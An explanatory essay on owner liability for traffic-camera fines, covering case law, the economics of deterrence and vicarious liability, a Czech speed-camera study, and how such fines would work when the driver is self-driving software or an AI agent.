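# Owner liability as a deterrent when the violator is software

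## What is owner liability, and why use it?

Owner liability penalises the registered owner of a thing for a violation committed with it, whoever or whatever was in control. Most people know it from traffic cameras. Sacramento, California, plans to start a fairly typical red-light camera programme in spring 2027. According to the City of Sacramento's *Automated Red Light Camera Enforcement Program* page, a camera will photograph the rear number plate of a car that runs the light, and the city will mail a notice to the registered owner. A first violation costs $100, and repeated ones can cost up to $500. The camera does not photograph the driver, and an owner who lent the car to a neighbour still gets the bill.

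For human drivers, owner liability is mostly an administrative convenience. It matters more now that it also applies to some driverless cars and people have proposed versions of it for AI agents, which are AI systems that act for a person or firm with little step-by-step supervision. An owner can at least talk to a neighbour who ran a red light in the owner's car, but when software was driving, deterrence depends on what the person who pays the fine does next.

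A camera ticket needs a detector, a plate and a registry. The detector, such as a radar or a sensor at the stop line, picks up the violation with no police officer present. The plate ties the violation to a vehicle, and the registry ties the vehicle to a name and address. None of this identifies the driver. The system also works badly when authorities can't access the registry or the law requires more than a name. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023) estimates that in 2019 EU countries detected 14.5 million offences by vehicles from another member state without identifying the driver on the spot. In about a fifth of those cases, the authorities never identified an offender. The Commission attributes half of these failures to technical problems and half to legal ones, such as having to verify who was driving.

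The question of whom to bill arises in most speeding enforcement, at least in Europe, where automatic cameras account for about 90% of detected speeding offences.

### Why bill the owner?

The basic argument for owner liability is that a car's owner is easier to identify than its driver. Chicago began installing cameras in 2003 and fined the owner $90 when a car ran a red light. Owners could avoid the fine by proving that the car had been stolen or sold, but not by proving that someone else was driving. Some owners who said they had not been driving sued, and a US federal appeals court rejected their case in *Idris v. City of Chicago* (Easterbrook, 2009). Judge Easterbrook reasoned that a camera reliably shows which car went through the light but is much less likely to show who was in it. If owners could avoid the fine by blaming a friend or a child, he reasoned, the city would find it essentially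 impossible to prove otherwise.

California's experience supports his view. For about thirty years its red-light cameras had to capture the driver's face, because only the driver was liable and the offence was criminal. The state had to prove identity beyond reasonable doubt, and some drivers covered their faces, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Automated traffic enforcement system programs* (2025). When police could not identify the driver, they wrote to the owner, who had no duty to answer. Thousands of violators escaped this way each year, according to the fact sheet for the reform bill, the California State Senate's *SB 720*. Los Angeles turned its cameras off in 2011, partly because of cost. Its council was also uneasy that the only people paying were those who did not know that the courts were reluctant to enforce the tickets. The bill became law in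 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB720* (2025). It lets cities send owners a civil penalty instead, and Sacramento's programme relies on it.

Owner liability also makes offences cheaper to process. New South Wales roughly halved the cost of handling a speeding offence when it made owners liable, according to the National Academies' *Speed Enforcement and Adjudication*, a US review from the late 1990s. Cameras need to photograph only the rear plate, which avoids recording drivers' faces and also catches motorcyclists, whose plates are at the back.

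Owner liability usually carries a smaller fine. In California, the old ticket came to nearly $500 and put a point on the driver's licence, while the ticket under the new law is $100 with no point. The new ticket can still deter as much, because deterrence depends, to a first approximation, on the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that a violation draws it. A $100 fine for every violation has the same expected value as a $500 fine for one violation in five. This comparison leaves out the licence point, which many drivers mind more than the fine. The committee's analysts still asked whether $100 was enough, given that some San Francisco parking tickets cost more.

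Critics also worried that a photograph of a plate proves only that a vehicle was at the intersection. The National Motorists Association, which opposed California's bill, predicted high-volume ticketing with little oversight, since camera vendors would no longer need to identify drivers or prepare much evidence. Cheap processing makes penalties more certain for people who broke the law, but it also lowers the cost of sending out bad tickets. The bill addresses this partly through procedure, requiring a warning period, a yellow light of proper length, and a hearing for owners who object.

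### How the bill is supposed to reach the driver

Easterbrook gave two ways that fining a car owner who did nothing wrong could change behaviour. The owner can refuse to lend the car again unless the driver repays the fine. Owners who expect to pay will also be more careful about whom they lend to. He pointed to similar rules outside traffic law. A US state may confiscate a car used in a crime from an owner who had no part in it, and a public housing authority may evict a tenant over a guest's misbehaviour. Both rules are meant to make the owner or tenant more watchful.

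Courts have upheld owner liability even when the owner could not realistically recover the fine from the driver. In 1998 the Dutch authorities fined Joost Falk 240 guilders (about €109) because someone driving his car had failed to give way to a pedestrian. Falk gave the prosecutor the driver's name and address but still had to pay. By then he was bankrupt and had fallen out with the driver, so he had no realistic way of getting the money back. In *Falk v. Niederlande* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of the presumption of innocence. Falk could contest the fine before a full court, and Dutch law excused owners whose cars had been taken against their will, sold, or hired out commercially for up to three months. The court described the rule as making an owner answer for the decision to let another person use the car. The Dutch justice minister had told parliament that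 recovering the money from the driver was the owner's business, and that the owner should not be able to leave that risk to society.

The same court reached a different result in *Krumpholz v Austria* (2010). Radar recorded Krumpholz's car at 181 km/h in a 130 km/h zone, and the authorities fined him for speeding after he did not answer a demand to name the driver. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *‘Deeming’ Traffic Offences Breaches Right to Presumption of Innocence and Silence*, the court held that a state may not deem someone to have committed the offence simply because they own the car. The two decisions are reasonably consistent, since the Dutch rule made Falk pay without accusing him of anything, whereas Austria treated Krumpholz as the driver. Owner liability here means the Dutch kind, in which owners must pay because they own the car.

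### Billing the driver instead

Driver liability penalises only a person identified as the driver. In Norway, the owner gets a letter after a camera photograph, but the police fine only a driver they have identified. Swedish authorities must prove that the owner was driving, and they cannot make the owner name anyone else, because Swedish law treats that as forced self-incrimination. *Verantwortlichkeit für Verkehrsverstöße in Europa* (2023), an article in a German motoring-law journal, reports that a working group of traffic lawyers concluded that the German constitution stands in the way of general owner liability. But the group suggested that legislators consider a limited version for minor fines, with an exemption for owners who can clear themselves.

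Identifying the driver is slow. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/3237* (2024) states that a requirement to identify the driver precisely makes it harder for authorities to process offences in bulk, and it sets up a procedure for countries to help one another find out who was driving.

Identifying the driver allows the state to issue demerit points, which are marks against a driver's licence that lead to suspension when enough accumulate. In California, two points can raise insurance rates by 20%, and four can bring a suspension. Someone with enough money can disregard many $100 fines but would find it harder to disregard the loss of a licence. The Transportation Research Board's *Speed safety cameras*, a summary of a US government research project, says the main doubt about owner liability is that it may do less to stop people from speeding again. It also notes that hardly anyone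 has tested this.

An archived European Commission page on speed enforcement lists Finland, Germany, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland under driver liability, and Belgium, France, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom under owner liability. The entries for Finland and Switzerland are out of date. Öörni (2012) explains that until 2006 Finnish police had to identify the driver before they could issue a fine. They now send it to the owner, who pays or appeals. Swiss police also start with the owner. In the United States, owner liability is the more common rule for speed cameras.

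### Letting the owner name the driver

A rebuttable presumption falls between the two. The law assumes the owner was responsible and lets the owner show otherwise, usually through driver nomination, in which the owner formally names the person who was driving and the penalty moves to that person. New Zealand does this for its speed and red-light cameras, according to New Zealand Police's *Transfer liability for the offence to someone else’s name*. Switzerland also uses nomination, according to the legal-information site myright.ch. The Australian state of Victoria has combined nomination with demerit points, which lets the state process offences cheaply while keeping some power over the driver's licence.

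The effect of owner liability depends on how the law treats an owner who was not driving. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Safety camera infractions* (2024), an owner rebuts the presumption by stating under oath that the car was stolen or in someone else's care. The owner does not have to name the other person, so an honest oath can mean that nobody pays. Hungary is stricter, and in extreme cases an owner there stays liable even after naming the driver, because there are no legally binding documents to prove it. In Finland, the rules discourage owners from covering for the driver. The Finnish Police's *Reply to a letter sent by the police on automatic traffic surveillance* warns that an owner who pays for somebody else's violation takes it onto their own driving record, where it counts towards a driving ban.

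Nomination works only if there is a person to name. Without a human driver, a system built on nomination either leaves the owner liable or needs a new rule about who counts as the driver.

### Two older ideas

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by someone else. In the standard case, an employer must pay for harm an employee causes at work. The usual justification is that the employer hires, trains and directs employees and can dismiss them, so the one who pays has the power to change how the work is done. Owner liability for cars uses the same reasoning, although some car owners have far less control than most employers. The Chicago owners gave the example of a parent in California whose child drives the family car at college in Chicago. Easterbrook accepted that the reasoning fit car owners imperfectly but thought it good enough for a $90 fine.

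Strict liability does not depend on fault. The state proves what happened, and having been careful is no defence. Chicago's fine is strict in this sense, since an owner who lends only to excellent drivers pays as much as one who lends to anybody. The European Commission uses the word more narrowly. It defines a "strict owner liability regime" as one where the authorities may still collect from the owner after the owner has identified the driver.

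### When the actor is software

The actor is the person or software whose choices produced the violation. If the car was borrowed, the actor is the borrower, who can face the owner's annoyance, repay the owner and drive differently in future. A driving system has no money or licence of its own to lose, and a notice sent to the owner does not affect its next decision.

A self-driving car chooses its actions by a learned or programmed rule called its policy, which is the same in every copy of a software release. If a release makes cars enter junctions too late on yellow, every car running it has that fault on every trip. A thousand human drivers have different habits, which the police have to correct more or less one driver at a time. A single software correction can reach the whole fleet, but until somebody makes it, a thousand tickets will not change how the fleet drives.

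The software's behaviour therefore changes only if someone alters its policy, restricts its use or switches it off. A fine could work by influencing the engineers. They could, for instance, build the cost of tickets into the training of the next version, which might then break fewer rules.

It therefore matters a lot who holds which controls:

- The developer is the firm that trains or builds the model or driving system and can change its policy.
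- The deployer is the firm or person that puts the system to work and sets its tasks, tools and permissions. A deployer can keep a car off certain streets or deny an agent access to a payment account, usually without being able to touch the underlying policy.
- The owner holds title to the thing, and for a car is the name in the registry.
- The user is whoever asks for the ride or types the request.

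A robotaxi company that writes its own software and runs its own cars is developer, deployer and owner at once, and the passenger is only a user. A family that buys a car with an automated driving feature owns the car and decides when to turn the feature on, while the manufacturer keeps control of the code. With AI agents, the roles can be divided among more parties. One firm may train the model, a travel agency may set it up to book flights, and a customer may give it a destination. Unlike a car, the agent has no number plate that identifies a registered owner, and it is not obvious which of the three would count as the owner.

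Easterbrook's two routes work differently when the driver is software. An owner cannot ask software for the $100 back and would have to seek it from the developer, by contract or in court. Instead of taking care in lending the car, the owner takes care in choosing which system to buy and when to run it. The robotaxi company employs the engineers who can rewrite the policy, though they may have more important work than saving it $100. The family can complain, stop using the feature or sell the car. In both cases, the test of owner liability is whether billing the owner gets the policy fixed.

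## When should a fine on the owner change what the actor does?

The economic theory of fines starts with a simpler case, in which one person both chooses the act and pays for it. The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 essay, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. People commit an offence if they expect to be better off than they would be doing something else. That depends on what they gain from the offence (Y), the probability of conviction (p) and the punishment, which Becker converts into money (f):

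expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

U is how much the person values each outcome. Someone who is indifferent to risk considers only the average outcome, so the expression reduces to Y − p × f. That person speeds whenever arriving sooner is worth more than the expected penalty.

Halving the probability of conviction (p) and doubling the punishment (f) would make no difference to a risk-neutral person. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a larger punishment, while people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction. People with experience of the courts commonly believed that a higher chance of conviction deterred crime more than a harsher punishment, and early statistical work on seven US felonies supported this view. Becker drew the slightly odd conclusion that offenders, on balance, like risk.

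Risk hardly matters to the operator of a large fleet, because its tickets amount to a regular bill of roughly predictable size. A driver who commits five violations a year, each with a one in ten chance of a ticket, has a 59% chance of getting none that year. An operator whose cars commit 5,000 violations a year should expect about 500 tickets, and if the detections are independent, the total will rarely be below 450 or above 550.

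Becker also pointed out that catching people costs money, while a fine only transfers it. If offenders care only about the probability of being caught times the fine (p × f), a government could save on police by catching very few people and fining them enormously. One obstacle he mentions is that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. Cameras make it relatively cheap to catch drivers with high probability, so a city that uses them can rely on small fines.

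### When it doesn't matter who pays

Under owner liability, the person who pays may not be the one who chose to break the law. Economists have mostly studied this problem for employers and employees. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) compares a rule that makes only the employee liable for a wrong with one that makes the employer liable too. Sykes discusses a result, which he traces to a 1982 article by Kornhauser among others, that the choice of rule makes no difference if the employee can pay any judgment in full and the two can cheaply make and enforce a contract.

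Suppose a courier runs a red light in a company van and the ticket is $100. Whether the law fines the company or the courier, their employment contract can require the other to cover the fine. The law therefore determines only who pays first, and the two end up with whichever arrangement suits them.

This equivalence can weaken deterrence. A company that promises to cover its couriers' tickets removes most of the effect of fining them, and Sykes gives reasons to expect employers to take on such costs. Employers are usually richer than their employees, can spread losses across many of them and can buy insurance more cheaply. The equivalence result therefore implies only that the burden ends up in the same place under either rule, and the driver may not feel it.

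The encyclopedia entry *Definition and Structures of Corporate Liability* calls this the neutrality principle and notes that its assumptions generally fail in practice. One reason is that employees often can't pay. Suppose an employee with $50,000 has a 1% chance of causing a $500,000 judgment. If only the employee is liable, a judgment leaves the victim $450,000 short. Together, the employer and employee are $4,500 better off on average than if they had to pay in full. They can share that gain, so an employer might even prefer to hire people with no money.

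Contracts also cost money to make and enforce. Negotiating over a $10 risk is rarely worth the time, and suing an employee for repayment is expensive. Sykes cites work from the 1940s and 1950s showing that employers very rarely sued. Most drivers can afford a $100 ticket, so for them the cost of contracting is probably a bigger problem than inability to pay. Company vehicles are a natural place to test the equivalence result because the owner and the driver already have a contract.

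Even an owner who wants the driver to be careful may have little influence over the driver's behaviour. In Sykes's analysis, an employer who can watch employees cheaply can give an instruction and dismiss anyone who ignores it. The threat can be fairly small because disobedience is sure to be discovered. An employer who learns only about accidents has to reward employees for avoiding them or penalise employees who have them. Careful employees sometimes have accidents too, so they will want higher pay for taking the risk, and a penalty large enough to work may be more than they own.

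A parent whose child drives the family car at a distant college can't see how the child drives, and phone instructions may not do much. A courier company with a speed recorder in every van can see how its couriers drive, tell them to slow down and dismiss those who don't.

### When fining the company isn't enough

Sometimes a company can't get its employees to be careful even though it wants them to be. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example in which the company already pays for all the harm its employees cause. Taking care costs an employee $2,000 a year personally and reduces the chance of causing a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1%. This prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so the company wants the employee to take care.

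But the company can't see whether the employee is careful. The worst it can do after an accident is withhold the year's pay, about $32,000. Being careful lowers the employee's chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, which is worth about $970. Since care costs $2,000, the employee isn't careful.

Now suppose the state also fines the employee $100,000 after an accident. The employee has the money, but in the example only the state can get at it. This is plausible partly because a state can jail people who don't pay. Being careful is now worth about $4,000 to the employee, so the employee takes care. The company must raise wages slightly to compensate for the risk of the fine, but its total cost per unit of output still falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would then reduce the company's own liability to $400,000, so that its payment and the employee's fine add up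 to the harm. That lowers the cost per unit to $37,000.

Raising the company's liability above $500,000 wouldn't have helped, because the company already had enough reason to want careful employees and had no ways left to influence them.

For human drivers, this is an argument for keeping some penalty on the driver alongside the fine on the owner. Demerit points fit the argument well because only a state, not an employer or parent, can suspend a licence.

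### Replacing the employee with software

Software has no assets, so it is the extreme case of Sykes's employee who can't pay. If the law penalised only drivers, nobody would pay when the driver was software, and owners would have a reason to prefer software to people. Fining the owner solves this problem, but the owner can't pass the fine on to the software.

Much of what makes employees hard to manage is also absent when the driver is software. A company that writes its own driving software doesn't have to reward the software for being careful or pay it extra for bearing risk. It can change the driving policy, and every car that runs the new release will drive differently. Polinsky and Shavell's reason for punishing someone besides the company mostly no longer applies. It could still apply to the engineers and managers, although a company can find out fairly easily whether they have released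 a fix.

Redesign therefore takes the place of passing on the fine, and the owner faces an ordinary investment decision. A fix pays for itself if

C < N × v × p × f × T

where C is the cost of the fix, N the number of vehicles, v the violations per vehicle per year, p the probability that a violation draws a ticket, f the fine and T the number of years over which the fix would save money.

Suppose a company has 1,000 driverless cars that each commit five violations a year. If one violation in ten leads to a $100 ticket, the company gets 500 tickets and pays $50,000 a year. If fixing the software costs $1 million, the fix would take 20 years to pay for itself, so the company would probably keep paying the tickets.

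Whether that is a bad outcome depends on how much harm the violations do. Suppose each one does $300 of harm on average, counting the occasional crash and the delay to other people. The 5,000 violations then cost society $1.5 million a year, and a $1 million fix would be worth it within eight months. The company doesn't make the fix because it pays only a thirtieth of that $1.5 million.

A fine is much more likely to lead to a software fix when the owner has a large fleet, because a fix costs about the same to write for ten cars as for ten thousand. An operator with 10,000 cars would pay $500,000 a year in tickets and recover the cost of the fix in two years. An owner of ten cars would pay only $500 a year, so it would never pay for the fix.

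A real company's calculation would usually be less favourable to the fix. At an interest rate of 5%, $50,000 a year forever is worth $1 million today, so the company with 1,000 cars would break even on the fix only if the tickets would otherwise continue forever. T may also be short. If the company plans to replace the whole driving system in three years, fixing the current one can save at most $150,000.

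The fix may have running costs as well. A more cautious policy might slow trips or send cars round the block looking for a legal place to stop. These costs grow with the fleet. In the example, tickets cost $50 per car per year, so if obeying the rule loses the company more than that in fares, the fix never pays, however large the fleet. Fines are therefore better at preventing mistakes, which the company would like to stop making anyway, than at preventing profitable violations.

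### How large the fine should be

If every violation led to a fine, the natural amount would be the harm the violation causes. Becker derived this for the case where catching offenders costs nothing. When catching them costs something, he would add that cost to the fine.

When only some violations draw a ticket, the fine also has to account for those that don't. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) lists this adjustment among the basic questions of law enforcement. The simplest method is to divide the harm by p, the probability of a ticket. With $300 of harm and a one in ten chance of a ticket, the fine should be $3,000. The company with 1,000 cars would then pay $1.5 million a year, equal to the harm it does, and would recover the cost of the fix in eight months.

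| Cars | Harm per year | Tickets per year at $100 | Time to repay a $1 million fix | Tickets per year at $3,000 | Time to repay a $1 million fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $15,000 | $500 | 2,000 years | $15,000 | 67 years |
| 1,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 | 20 years | $1.5 million | 8 months |
| 10,000 | $15 million | $500,000 | 2 years | $15 million | under a month |

In *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, the legal economist Cooter (1999) makes a similar adjustment to damages for deliberate wrongs. He thinks ordinary compensation is enough for lapses by people trying to comply. A company that keeps running the software despite having hundreds of tickets on file for the same fault looks more like a deliberate wrongdoer.

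Dividing the harm by p, the chance that a violation draws a ticket, works only if somebody knows p. If half of all violations actually drew a ticket, a $3,000 fine would cost the company an average of $1,500 per violation, five times the harm. The company might then spend far too much on avoiding tickets or withdraw a useful service. p is hard to estimate because it depends on how many violations the cameras missed. A $3,000 fine also does little to deter an owner who can't pay it.

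The larger fine also doesn't make the fix worth buying for the owner of ten cars. If those are the only cars with the fault, the owner is right not to buy it, since $1 million is too much to spend on preventing $15,000 of harm a year. But suppose 1,000 owners each have ten cars running the same software. The fault now does $15 million of harm a year and a single fix would end it, yet each owner still pays only $15,000. The fine would have to be $100,000 per ticket for one owner to recover the cost of the fix in two years. Even then the owner probably couldn't make the fix, because only the developer can change the policy.

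The equivalence result applies here too, with the owner and developer in place of the employer and employee. If owners could cheaply recover their fines from the developer, it would pay all 1,000 bills and have a strong reason to fix the fault. It wouldn't matter whom the state billed. But at $100 a ticket, each car's fines come to only $50 a year. By Sykes's point about negotiation, buyers and sellers of cars are unlikely to bargain over a risk so small compared with the price.

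### A better policy or less use

An owner can also avoid fines by using the car less. Economists distinguish between care, or how carefully people do something, and activity level, or how much of it they do. For a driverless car, care mostly means the quality of the driving policy, and activity level means how many trips the car makes.

Each car in the example does $1,500 of harm a year. If the fine is $100, its owner pays $50 of that. A car that makes $400 a year in profit before fines therefore stays on the road, although it does more harm than it earns. If the fine is $3,000, the owner pays the full $1,500 and has a reason to take the car off the road or keep it away from the places where it breaks the law. This may be the only response open to an owner who can't change the code, and it could be much cheaper than a fix. For example, if most of the violations happen at one awkward junction,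 the owner may only need to route the car around it.

The activity level also depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, people pay only if they were less careful than the law requires. A company whose software met the standard would pay nothing for any remaining harm, so it would have no reason to run fewer cars. Under strict liability, it would pay for that harm too. Polinsky and Shavell would combine the rules, applying negligence to employees and strict liability to companies. Employees would then have a strong incentive to be careful, because enough care spares them any punishment, and the price of the company's product would still include the cost of the harm that careful employees cause.

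A 2019 Cato Institute article makes a similar case for holding carmakers liable for car accidents. It argues that carmakers are in the best position to reduce accident costs and would charge enough for cars to cover them. In the example, if a robotaxi gave 5,000 rides a year, its fare would need to rise by 30 cents per ride to cover its $1,500 of harm. Some passengers might then take the bus.

Traffic tickets make owners pay for only part of the harm their cars cause. The owner of a fleet that obeys every rule pays nothing through tickets for congestion or for crashes that involve no violation. Reducing the use of driverless cars can also increase harm. If they do less harm per mile than human drivers, and only driverless cars face the $3,000 fine, some passengers will switch to cars with human drivers.

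### Fines as prices

With a $100 fine and a one-in-ten chance of a ticket, a violation costs the operator $10 on average. An operator that breaks the rule whenever doing so is worth more than $10 is treating the fine as a price. Becker didn't object to this. He argued that any punishment is a price, and that six months in jail can be the price of stealing a car. He mentions a cartoon in which police use a sign on their car to advertise a $5 fine for every mile per hour over the limit and invite drivers to choose a speed they can afford.

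Cooter had drawn a sharper distinction in a 1984 article, "Prices and Sanctions". According to a 1985 summary in *Regulation*, then the magazine of the American Enterprise Institute, he defined a price as money that people pay for doing something permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. The cost of a priced activity rises gradually as people do more of it, while a sanction makes the cost jump as soon as someone crosses the legal line. Since most sanctions are more than large enough to deter most people, moderate changes in their size have less effect than moving the line, and that effect is small. People respond more to changes in a price, because they are already weighing it against what they gain.

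Cooter recommends prices when officials can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity there should be, and sanctions when they know what people should do but can't measure the harm in each case. Running a red light seems closer to the second situation, because most people agree that cars should stop, and few cities could say whether the average violation does $300 of harm or $3,000.

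The owner's $100 ticket is partly a price and partly a sanction. Like a price, it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. But a price would normally vary with the harm, and the ticket is the same whether the junction was empty or full of schoolchildren. Many human drivers probably treat it as a sanction anyway because they feel that running a red light is wrong, but a company can more easily treat it as an expense.

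Software could follow that reasoning exactly. If engineers train a driving policy with a cost of $10 for each violation, it may learn to break the rule whenever that saves more than $10. If one violation in ten is fined, a $3,000 fine would raise the cost to $300, the average harm, and the cars would break the rule only when the benefit exceeded that harm, as a price is meant to ensure. If legislators want the cars to stop at every red light, it is better to base the fine on the company's gain, as Cooter's 1999 paper argues for forbidden acts generally. A violation worth $500 to the company would then call for a fine of more than $5,000. A penalty that rises abruptly, such as losing permission to operate, could have the same effect.

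A small fine can make behaviour worse. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents sometimes arrived after closing time, so a teacher had to stay with their children. After the researchers had counted late arrivals for four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, or with a parking ticket of 75.

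Late arrivals at the six centres rose from an average of eight a week before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and the average over the last four weeks was nearly 19. At the other four centres, the average gradually fell from ten to about eight.

One popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and stopped feeling guilty once they could pay. The explanation Gneezy and Rustichini develop in most detail is that the fine changed what parents believed could happen if they were late. The original contract didn't specify a penalty, so parents may have worried that if they were late too often, the centre would do something serious, such as expel the child. Once the centres announced the fine, parents had reason to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed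 it after the centres removed the fine. This explains why lateness stayed high, though slow-returning guilt might explain it too.

This was a small study of parents, and Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that nobody would be late if the fine were very large. The guilt explanation doesn't apply to software, but the information explanation could apply to the company that runs it. An operator that doesn't know how a city will react to illegal stops may be cautious, because it could lose its permit. If the city starts sending $100 tickets and does nothing else, the operator may conclude that $100 is all an illegal stop will ever cost.

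## Do camera tickets sent to owners change driving?

A ticket may change how the person who gets it drives afterwards (specific deterrence), and the threat of a ticket may slow down people who have never had one (general deterrence). Most research on speed cameras compares roads with and without them, so it measures the combined effect.

The best evidence on specific deterrence comes from the Czech Republic, where the car's owner receives the ticket. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, tracked more than a million cars passing speed cameras in a suburb of Prague. After a ticket, a car broke the speed limit about a third less often, and the effect was still present two years later.

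### How the Czech cameras work

The suburb, Říčany, is a commuter town of 16,000 people that installed cameras on five roads in 2014. Each camera zone is several hundred metres long, and the system calculates a car's average speed from when it enters and leaves. The system records every car, including those that obey the limit. This is unusual because most research on reoffending observes people again only if the police catch them again. The data cover 26 million rides by 1.3 million cars, about 48,000 of which got at least one ticket.

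For speeding by up to 40 km/h over the limit, the town sends the ticket to the car's owner. The fine is about $40 for up to 20 km/h over and about $85 above that. Around 80% of owners pay right away, which closes the case. If an owner doesn't pay, the case goes to a kind of trial, where the authority may hold the owner liable for a violation by an unspecified driver. The fine for a minor offence then rises to between roughly $65 and $110. The trial can also identify the actual driver, who can then get demerit points, but officials told the researchers that this was very rare.

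An owner who gets a camera ticket pays only the fine. The ticket adds no points to the owner's license, insurers don't find out about it, and the next ticket costs the same. In Becker's model, a driver who already knew the chance of a ticket would have no reason to slow down after getting one, because the expected penalty for the next violation hasn't changed. Drivers who do slow down have probably learned something about their chance of getting a ticket.

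### What happened after a ticket

The police sent tickets only to cars that the system measured at 14 km/h or more over the limit, and they kept this threshold secret. Drivers at 13.9 and 14.1 km/h over are practically alike, but only the second driver's car gets a ticket. A regression discontinuity design therefore treats ticketing near the threshold as almost random. Dušek and Traxler took each car's fastest ride in a four-month period and compared cars just above the threshold with cars just below it over the following four months.

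Ambulances and some foreign cars never got tickets, and some of the later rides happened before the letter arrived. About 80% of later rides by cars just above the threshold came after a ticket, compared with almost none for cars just below. The researchers scaled up the difference in driving between the two groups to allow for this.

In the study, a ticket reduced the share of rides over the speed limit from 30% to 20%. Rides fast enough to earn another ticket fell by 70%, from 0.7% of all rides to 0.2%. Average speed fell by only about 1.5 km/h, or 3%, since most rides were already under the limit. The cars used the roads as often as before, so owners weren't simply avoiding the cameras.

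These results apply only to cars whose fastest ride was close to 14 km/h over the limit. An event study, which compares the same car before and after its first ticket, covers a wider group. But the ride that leads to a ticket is unusually fast by definition, so the car would probably look slower afterwards even if the ticket had no effect. Dušek and Traxler therefore left that ride out.

Among the 16,407 cars in the event study that got the cheaper ticket, 27% of rides were over the limit in the week before it arrived. The share fell by 7 percentage points in the first week and soon settled about 10 points lower. The researchers also followed 4,291 regularly observed cars for two years and found no return to speeding. But these cars kept passing the same visible cameras, which may have reminded their drivers of the ticket, and some got a second ticket, so the result is weaker evidence about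 what would happen if the cameras were removed.

How quickly the ticket arrives doesn't seem to matter much. In a follow-up study, Dušek and Traxler again found a strong and lasting drop in speeding, but no robust difference between swift and delayed tickets, although the experts they surveyed had expected one.

### What the drivers learned

Dušek and Traxler explain the results with a model much like Becker's, except that the expected penalty rises with the car's speed and the driver can only estimate it. The driver speeds up until going slightly faster would add as much to the expected penalty as to the benefit. In Říčany, the true chance of a ticket is zero up to 14 km/h over the limit and close to one above that, but drivers don't know this and have to guess.

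A driver ticketed for going 16 km/h over the limit might conclude that 16 over is too fast. The driver might then try 15, get another ticket, try 13, and eventually settle just below the threshold. Dušek and Traxler call this fine-grained updating. Under coarse updating, the driver concludes that any speed over the limit is risky and slows down much more.

Most drivers seem to have slowed down in general, without working out the speed that triggers a ticket. Rides at 7 to 14 km/h over the limit fell about as sharply as rides at 14 to 21 over, although the slower ones would never have led to a ticket. If drivers had worked out the threshold, their speeds should have clustered just below it. The researchers found no such cluster, even among local cars that passed the cameras often. Drivers who went on to get a second ticket may have been more calculating.

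Tickets also reduced speeding in other camera zones, by 32%, compared with 29% in the zone where the car was ticketed. Drivers didn't appear to make up lost time on a camera-free stretch of about a kilometre between two of the zones. But this finding is fairly weak, because few cars drove that route and the stretch has a traffic light in the middle.

Keeping the enforcement threshold secret is useful because drivers learn only roughly from tickets where it lies, so they leave themselves a margin. This might not work on a company that runs driverless cars. Its cars can log their exact speeds, and after a few hundred tickets an engineer could sort the rides by speed and see that tickets start at, say, 14 km/h over the limit. If the company only wanted to avoid fines, it could then set its cars to drive 13 km/h over.

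A person who gets a ticket realises that the cameras work and slows down on the next trip. Driving software doesn't learn from a ticket by itself, so in a driverless fleet any learning is up to the engineers. A ticket might help them if they hadn't known that the software was speeding. But if the company already knew, and had decided that fixing it wasn't worth the money, it would learn nothing from one more $40 ticket. The strong response in Říčany came from people who had underestimated their chance of a ticket, so it's a poor guide to how such a company would respond.

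### Did the larger fine work better?

The system deducts 3 km/h from every measurement to head off appeals, so the fine rises from $40 to $85 at a measured speed of 23 km/h over the limit. This gave Dušek and Traxler a second threshold, where owners on both sides got tickets but those above it paid about twice as much.

The larger fine made little difference. None of the main estimates was statistically significant, although all pointed towards slower driving. In the event study, the share of rides over the limit fell by nearly the same amount after either fine. *Learning from Law Enforcement*, the journal version (Dušek and Traxler, 2022), describes the extra effect as small but imprecisely estimated. Traxler put it more strongly in Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers*, saying that the amount of the fine was not important for the change in behaviour.

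That claim goes a little further than the data. The comparison at the second threshold included only about 16,000 cars, against 225,000 at the first, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. In light traffic, where drivers have the most room to speed, the larger fine seems to have cut the share of rides over the limit by a further 8 percentage points. Research on tickets from police officers also found that the size of the fine matters somewhat. *Should the Punishment Fit the Crime?* (Goncalves and Mello, 2022) used differences in how harsh officers are to estimate that an extra $100 reduced the chance of a new speeding offence in the following year by about 7%.

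Everyone in Říčany faced the same schedule of fines, so the study tested whether having paid $85 instead of $40 makes people slow down more. It didn't test how people would respond if they expected to pay more next time because the town had raised every fine to $85, or to $3,000. That response matters much more for a fleet operator, which can read the schedule and calculate its costs in advance. The Czech result is therefore no reason to think that higher fines wouldn't change such a company's behavior.

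### Effects on whole roads

The Czech comparison provides very little evidence about general deterrence, because cars just above and just below the threshold drove past the same cameras, so any caution the cameras caused in all drivers cancels out. In lines of three cars, though, when the first car's owner had received a ticket, the two cars behind it also sped less, possibly because it held them up.

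The fall in average speed would probably prevent some crashes. *Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed* (Amancio, Cecy Gadda and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Health Organization estimate that each extra 1 km/h raises the risk of an injury crash by about 3%. By that rule, a drop of 1.5 km/h would reduce the risk by around 4%. Dušek and Traxler suggest a reduction closer to 10% for accidents in general, based on studies of speed limits and police crackdowns.

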